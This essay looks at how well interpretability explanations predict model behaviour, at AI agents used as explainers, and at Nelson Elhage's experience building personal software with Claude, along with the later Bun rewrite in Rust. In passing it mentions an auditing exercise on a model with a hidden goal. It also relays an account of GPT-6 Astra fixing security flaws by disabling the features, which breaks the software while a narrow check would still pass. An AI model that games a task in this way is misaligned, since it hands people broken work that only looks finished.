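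### Whether explanations predict behaviour

By 2026, researchers were testing explanations more strictly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a circuit accounts for a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. One of their tests used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and sentences in which one of two names appears twice. After "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", for example, the model should continue with "Mary". Other researchers had published a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in 2023, which became one of the best-known results in the field.

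Zhang and colleagues kept the circuit running and replaced the output of the other heads with averages. They did the same with circuits that automated methods had found. The circuits chose the same name as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The 2023 circuit reproduced 15.2% of the mistakes.

High overall agreement can therefore mean very little. In a later test set of 26,000 prompts, GPT-2 made 225 mistakes, so someone who knew nothing about its internals would have been correct more than 99% of the time by predicting that it would always be right. An explanation is worth having for the cases where that prediction fails, but the circuit did badly on those cases.

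The researchers recovered many of the mistakes by searching the heads that the 2023 circuit had left out and restoring 63 of their contributions at particular token positions. On the 26,000 prompts, the circuit then reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. This supports the reply that people can extend a description where it fails, but the description had to become longer, because the short version explained how the model succeeds and left out much of what makes it fail. Results on other tasks varied. One circuit for completing code documentation reproduced mistakes slightly better than correct answers. On some science questions, the gap between the two shrank once the researchers compared cases in which the model was equally close to changing its answer.

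Examining a model's internals may also add little to what its output already shows. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to get sums in different formats right when it uses the same components for them. But entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible answers, predicted correctness at least as well. Combining entropy with information about the shared components did improve the prediction.

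More favourable evidence came in July 2026 from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word later. They called the collection of these patterns the J-space. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four questions, and the answers changed to China's capital, language, continent and currency.

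One description, that this pattern stands for the country in question, correctly predicted what would happen in four different tasks. That is much closer to what Elhage wanted than an explanation of a single prompt. But the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the activity inside the model. When the researchers removed its contents, Claude could hardly do multi-step reasoning, yet it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which language Claude said a passage was in, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish, and the words in the J-space do not explain how.

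Researchers still disagree about how much such experiments establish. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues wrote that attention was shifting from what people can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation. They proposed five principles for drawing conclusions from such observations, based partly on similar problems in neuroscience.

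### AI systems as explainers

If a person needs hours to understand the circuit for one short prompt, people cannot describe a large model by hand. Researchers have begun to give the work to language models. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces a circuit, groups features that play similar roles, and has a language model interpret the groups and check its interpretation. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had an AI agent propose competing explanations of a feature and test them on new prompts. This gave better results than asking for a label once.

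*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such explanations are right. It tested a language model agent on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the agent's explanations could be compared with the correct ones. The agent received the relevant components, usually one or two per network. It observed each one, formed a hypothesis, and wrote code to test it by changing the component's activations.

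The best of the four language models tested chose the right one of five general roles for 79% of the components. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. The best score for describing what the whole network did was 83%. Written descriptions of individual components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The better models usually began with a reasonable hypothesis and went wrong later, by testing it incompletely or writing code that failed to run. One agent correctly explained eight of ten components in a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

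Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to reconstruct the vector from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Descriptions earned a higher reward when the reconstruction was closer to the original, and the trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors.

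The descriptions helped researchers trace a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In an exercise based on a model with a hidden goal, AI agents given these descriptions found the cause more often than agents without them. The agents with descriptions sometimes succeeded without seeing the training data. Features from an older method gave no reliable benefit.

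The descriptions can also be false. When given a text about Korean history, the system named a historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and they trusted a claim more if it recurred at several tokens. They also said the method cannot currently show which algorithms a model implements. It can show what information a model holds at a given moment, which is often what an investigator needs. But Elhage had asked how the model computes with that information.

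### Elhage's move to pretraining

The interpretability team has changed direction since Elhage wrote his post. Anthropic says the team's early work focused on mapping models' internal mechanisms, and that the team now increasingly uses its methods to find out why real models behave as they do.

Elhage has moved to the pretraining team and gives no reason on his website. He may have given up on the aim he described in 2022, thought others could pursue it better, or wanted a different engineering problem. He was still publishing interpretability research in 2023. His statements about how far people might get in understanding neural networks date from 2022, before his former colleagues could trace a circuit through Claude.

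## What AI changes, according to Elhage

A small programming project in January 2025 changed what Elhage expected of language models. He described it in *Building personal software with Claude*, which he published around 27 January. The aggregator Bored Reading listed the post as three days old on 30 January.

### An afternoon's work

Elhage keeps his notes in Obsidian, an application that stores them as plain text files on the user's disk. He also edits them in Emacs, a text editor that users can extend in a language called Emacs Lisp. The extension obsidian.el connects the two. As his collection grew, opening any note froze the editor, at first for a few seconds and eventually for a minute or more, because the extension kept rescanning every note for tags and other metadata.

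Other users had already tried to speed up the extension. Elhage had never optimised Emacs Lisp, so he planned a separate scanner in Rust, a language he knew better. It would write its results as JSON, a common text format for structured data, for the extension to read. He uploaded the whole extension, about 1,000 lines, and asked Claude for a first version. He apparently used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he mentions its reputation for writing code.

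Claude found the roughly 200 lines involved in the scan and worked out what data they passed to the rest of the extension. It then designed a JSON format for those data and rewrote the logic in about 150 lines of Rust, which compiled and worked on the first try. Elhage next asked it to write the Emacs side using advice, a feature that changes how a function behaves without editing its source file. That worked too, except that both programs added the # sign that marks a tag, so #writing came out as ##writing. He described the symptom and let Claude choose which program to fix. In one case he timed, the time fell from 90 seconds to about 15 milliseconds, a factor of 6,000.

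The project took about an afternoon, and Elhage wrote almost none of the code. He never checked how well the Rust scanner matched the Lisp it replaced, and said he didn't care unless he noticed a bug. If he did, he could turn it into a test case and ask Claude for a fix without studying the code himself, whereas with Lambda he had insisted on understanding everything first.

### Impressions that go out of date

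Elhage had expected Claude to be a small help, like a better search engine for documentation. It surprised him, even though he worked at Anthropic, had seen the model solve the company's interview questions, and had heard other engineers praise it. He concluded that impressions of a model formed 6 or 12 months earlier are "almost surely badly out of date", and that knowing this in the abstract does not correct them. The only remedy he knew was to keep using the models, even on tasks where he expected them to fail, and to read reports from others who do the same.

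Later results support Elhage's view that impressions of AI go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional, as judged by evaluators. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5, from September, scored about 21%, so a two-month-old impression could be wrong by a factor of two. In Platformer's *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer*, a journalist who went back to Claude after a year away describes a change of mind much like Elhage's.

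Using a model is a less reliable way to learn how much time it saves. In a 2025 trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer. They were working on projects they knew well, with the tools of early 2025. Elhage was doing less familiar work, where a model can help more, so his statement that Claude sped the project up substantially is plausible. But he could compare the time it took only with his own estimate of how long it would have taken without Claude.

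While drafting the post, Elhage noticed his amazement wearing off. He began to think he should have expected the result and that the task was perhaps not so impressive. He decided that both reactions were valid, because what Claude had just done would have sounded like impossible science fiction two or three years earlier, but was also roughly what people in the field had predicted a year before. He thought exponential improvement keeps people permanently between awe and "more of the same".

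The mathematics of exponential growth explains why that could last. A quantity f that grows exponentially at rate k multiplies by the same factor over any period of length T, whenever the period starts:

f(t + T) / f(t) = e^(kT)

At any date, the models of two years earlier look weaker by the same proportion, and the latest step looks like the one before. Elhage did not say which quantity he had in mind, and not every measure can keep growing this way, since a success rate has to level off before 100%. The calm reaction can also mislead, because steady improvement may take a model from failing at a job to doing it within a year, and a smooth trend does not make losing that job less serious for the people who did it.

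Elhage had two particular reasons for playing down what Claude had done. It had handled only about 1,000 lines of code, while many of his projects involve hundreds of thousands or millions, and it had been translating, which language models are generally good at. The size objection did not last. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude to port Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, more than 500 times as much code as Elhage had uploaded, and the port took 11 days. Sumner thought a small team would have needed a full year. The translation objection still applies, because the old code specified what the new code had to do.

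### Working between fixed interfaces

An interface is the agreed form in which one part of a program passes data to another. In Elhage's project it was the JSON that the scanner wrote and the Emacs code read. When he wanted a new feature, he asked Claude to add it to the scanner, looked at the JSON, and only then asked for the matching change in Emacs. He wasn't sure how often this was necessary, but he did it as much for himself as for Claude. It helped him feel that he understood what was happening and knew where to step in, as he might with a more junior engineer.

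Elhage expected that having people define the boundaries and Claude work between them would remain "a powerful pattern" for the immediate future. He also presumed that Claude would handle larger and larger subsystems mostly on its own. Even in his own project, he only partly defined the boundaries. He chose a Rust program with JSON output, but Claude decided what the JSON would contain.

Sumner decided to port the whole program at once and keep its existing architecture. Bun's test suite makes about a million individual checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, it could run unchanged against the Rust version. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should map to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, Sumner set the system to work on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, copies of Claude working in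 the same directory began running commands that disrupted each other's changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands and started again.

One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. Further copies fixed any faults these reviewers found. When the same kind of fault kept appearing, Sumner tried to change the process that produced it. This is the growth in scale that Elhage anticipated, and it left Sumner much further from the code than Elhage, who could look at the JSON after each change. At its peak, Sumner's system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

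Both better tools and better models made this possible. Elhage had spent much of his afternoon copying code out of a chat window and pasting error messages back in, and he thought the tools for using language models lagged far behind what the models could do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* places that way of working in 2023–2025 and says today's agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

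The more independently a model works, the more important it is that the request captures what the person wants. In October 2026 the programmer Simon Willison, whose blog Elhage mentions reading, relayed an account from a game developer who had asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. According to Willison (2026), the model secured the insecure features by turning them off, so everything stopped working. A check that looked only for the listed vulnerabilities would have passed.

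### What becomes scarce when code is cheap

Elhage had thought for some time that lines of code are relatively easy to produce, and that the valuable things in software are understanding what the code does and why, and knowing what code to write. In a footnote he credits *Programming as Theory Building*, a 1985 paper by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, as one of the first he knows of to capture the idea. Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program, meaning the knowledge that lets them explain why each part is as it is and change the program sensibly when requirements change. He thought documentation could not fully convey that knowledge, so a program could remain in use after the only people able to maintain it were gone.

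Elhage expected language models to greatly increase the imbalance, at least in the short term. Anyone could now generate thousands of lines of code for a few cents, but no person would understand them, and models were "for now" worse at debugging, refactoring, designing and maintaining code than at producing it. He therefore suspected that insight and good design would become more valuable than ever. His argument assumes that models won't also provide the understanding that people lack.

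By 2026 that had partly changed. Much of the work on Bun was debugging and refactoring, and Claude did it. One of its reviewers found that some of the new Rust code passed memory to a library that would need it later, then released that memory immediately. The library would have used the memory after its release and then released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, so finding the fault required knowing how two systems interact over time, which is close to what Elhage meant by understanding.

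Sumner nevertheless tried to preserve the team's knowledge of the code, which Naur considered essential to maintaining a program. To keep Bun maintainable after the rewrite, Sumner chose to make the Rust look like a mechanical, file-by-file conversion of the Zig and leave most improvements until later, so that programmers who knew the old version could find their way around the new one.

Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, did not trust the result. Sumner had relied largely on the test suite to justify merging more than a million new lines. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) pointed out that the same suite had missed the bugs in the Zig version that Sumner gave as the reason for leaving Zig, and asked why it should be sufficient for a million lines that no person had reviewed.

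In an older post that he lists among his favourites, Elhage proposed thinking of a test suite as a classifier that predicts whether a change is safe to ship, which helps make the objection precise. Bun's suite had already classed some unsafe changes as safe. Its developers had also built it around the mistakes people make, and a model may make different ones. Sumner had other protection, though. The Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun, except in sections marked as unsafe, and the reviewing copies of Claude caught faults that the compiler missed. Kelley's argument shows that passing the tests was weak evidence by itself, but it doesn't show that the port was bad.

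According to Sumner, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the Rust port of Bun since 17 June 2026, and "barely anyone noticed". Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code in July and found an unreleased version of Bun inside, which he thought was convincing evidence of the switch. Widespread use without apparent problems is evidence that the port works. Elhage applied the same standard to his scanner, but a hidden bug there could hurt only him, while Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month.

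Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee than tests, which cover only the inputs somebody tried. A programmer states a property exactly and supplies a mathematical proof that the program has it. A simple, trusted program then checks every step, so nobody has to read the code or the proof to rely on the result. This used to be extremely slow, and proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after patching bugs. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

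Such proofs remove much of the need to understand how code works, but someone still has to choose which property to prove. A proof that Elhage's scanner never crashes would have been valid even while the scanner was mistakenly producing ##writing. He could have asked for a proof that the Rust and the Lisp always find the same tags, but then the Rust would have had to reproduce any mistakes in the Lisp. A person who knows what the notes are for has to decide what counts as correct.

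Elhage's *Performance of the Python 3.14 tail-call interpreter* gives a good example of accurate checks that misled people. In early 2025, Python's developers adopted a new design for the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, and measured an average speed-up of 10–15%. Elhage was impressed but could not explain why the change helped so much. After about three weeks of experiments, he found that most of the gain came from a fault in the comparison. The older design relied on hundreds of separate jump instructions, and a recent version of the Clang compiler had merged them, leaving 3 where the previous version produced 332. The new design avoided this problem, but it was only about 1–5% faster than a properly compiled version of the old one.

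Every version of the interpreter computed the same answers, so no test of its output could have revealed the fault. The benchmarks also measured the programs correctly. Elhage found the problem because the result did not fit his understanding of processors and compilers. He wrote that when researchers at Anthropic hear of an improvement in machine learning, they often ask first what baseline it was compared with. Kelley similarly complained that the speed gain from Bun's rewrite came from an optimisation that the Zig version could have used.

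Checking can therefore replace understanding when someone has already stated the question exactly, but it helps less with noticing that the question is the wrong one. Elhage's prediction holds up best for noticing such mistakes and for knowing what a program is supposed to do. It has held up less well for the detailed knowledge of code needed to debug it, because models now supply much of that knowledge.

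He also guessed that people would design systems differently once code became easy to produce. They might write modules that are easy to delete, so that a later model could rewrite them from scratch, and might mix programming languages more freely. In May 2026, Willison quoted remarks that the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto made after the Bun port, calling programming languages increasingly interchangeable and saying that "Rust is expendable". But Bun's developers could replace the code only because they kept the tests, which had taken years to accumulate, and a team without such tests would find its old code much harder to replace.

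### Software for one person

Elhage was most excited about writing small programs for himself again. As a student he had relied on many tools that he and his friends had made to solve their own problems, and they had believed they could shape their own computing environment. He had since mostly stopped making such tools. More and more data sat in cloud services, and even a small program had to deal with complicated login systems and frameworks that kept changing. He had also learned in his career to write everything as though it would run at massive scale for years. Elhage felt "a glimmer of hope" that he could describe the tool he wanted and let Claude handle these nuisances, which would also keep him from being a perfectionist about the details.

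His own project hardly tested this hope, since Obsidian keeps its notes as ordinary files and the scanner never had to log in to anything. Later examples are more encouraging. Platformer's *Claude Code for writers* describes how a journalist who knew no programming language beyond HTML, the code that marks up web pages, made a personal website in about an hour. In jmmv.dev's *Reflections on vibecoding ticket.el* (2026), a programmer describes building an Emacs extension with AI without looking at the code. By May 2026 a Hacker News commenter was comparing all software to an Emacs configuration file, which each user keeps adapting to personal taste. These accounts come from enthusiasts and don't show how many people make such programs or keep using them.

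Not everyone enjoys this. The programmer Nolan Lawson was as surprised as Elhage by what Claude could do, but said that working this way "completely sucks out the joy" of software development. In the passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Lawson describes feeling like a babysitter, reading through reams of generated code to spot the bugs. Elhage skipped that review, which he could do because the program was for his own use. That may be one reason he found the excitement in personal software.

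### How far the case reaches

One small translation task, with a clear goal and a user who would notice if it failed, cannot support general claims about software engineering. Elhage offered most of his general claims as expectations or guesses, and the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere. The port of Bun shows that AI can handle translation at a larger scale. On the Remote Labor Index, which covers work beyond translation, the best-scoring AI still falls short of a professional's standard on more than half of the projects.

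Elhage also works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he has a reason to think well of the model. But his post is fairly candid. He reported the bug, Claude's confusion in long conversations and the poor tools, and wrote that models "fall well short of expert human performance". Kelley is the most useful source on the larger point because he has no wish to flatter Anthropic or Sumner. He had not thought the technology could manage the port, but conceded that it had.

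Elhage wrote in 2025 that models were useful but could not yet do his job. His job has changed since then, at least if his team is typical. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). One signatory was Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, where Elhage works. Joseph wrote in a comment on the statement's website that models were doing more of the work every month, including building infrastructure, optimising code, and designing and analysing experiments (copied in akrolsmir, 2026). Elhage had said four years earlier that Anthropic was short of engineering, and models were now doing some of it.

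Joseph added that a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society. Elhage appears to have said nothing publicly about catastrophic risk, AI timelines, pausing development or AI's wider effect on jobs.
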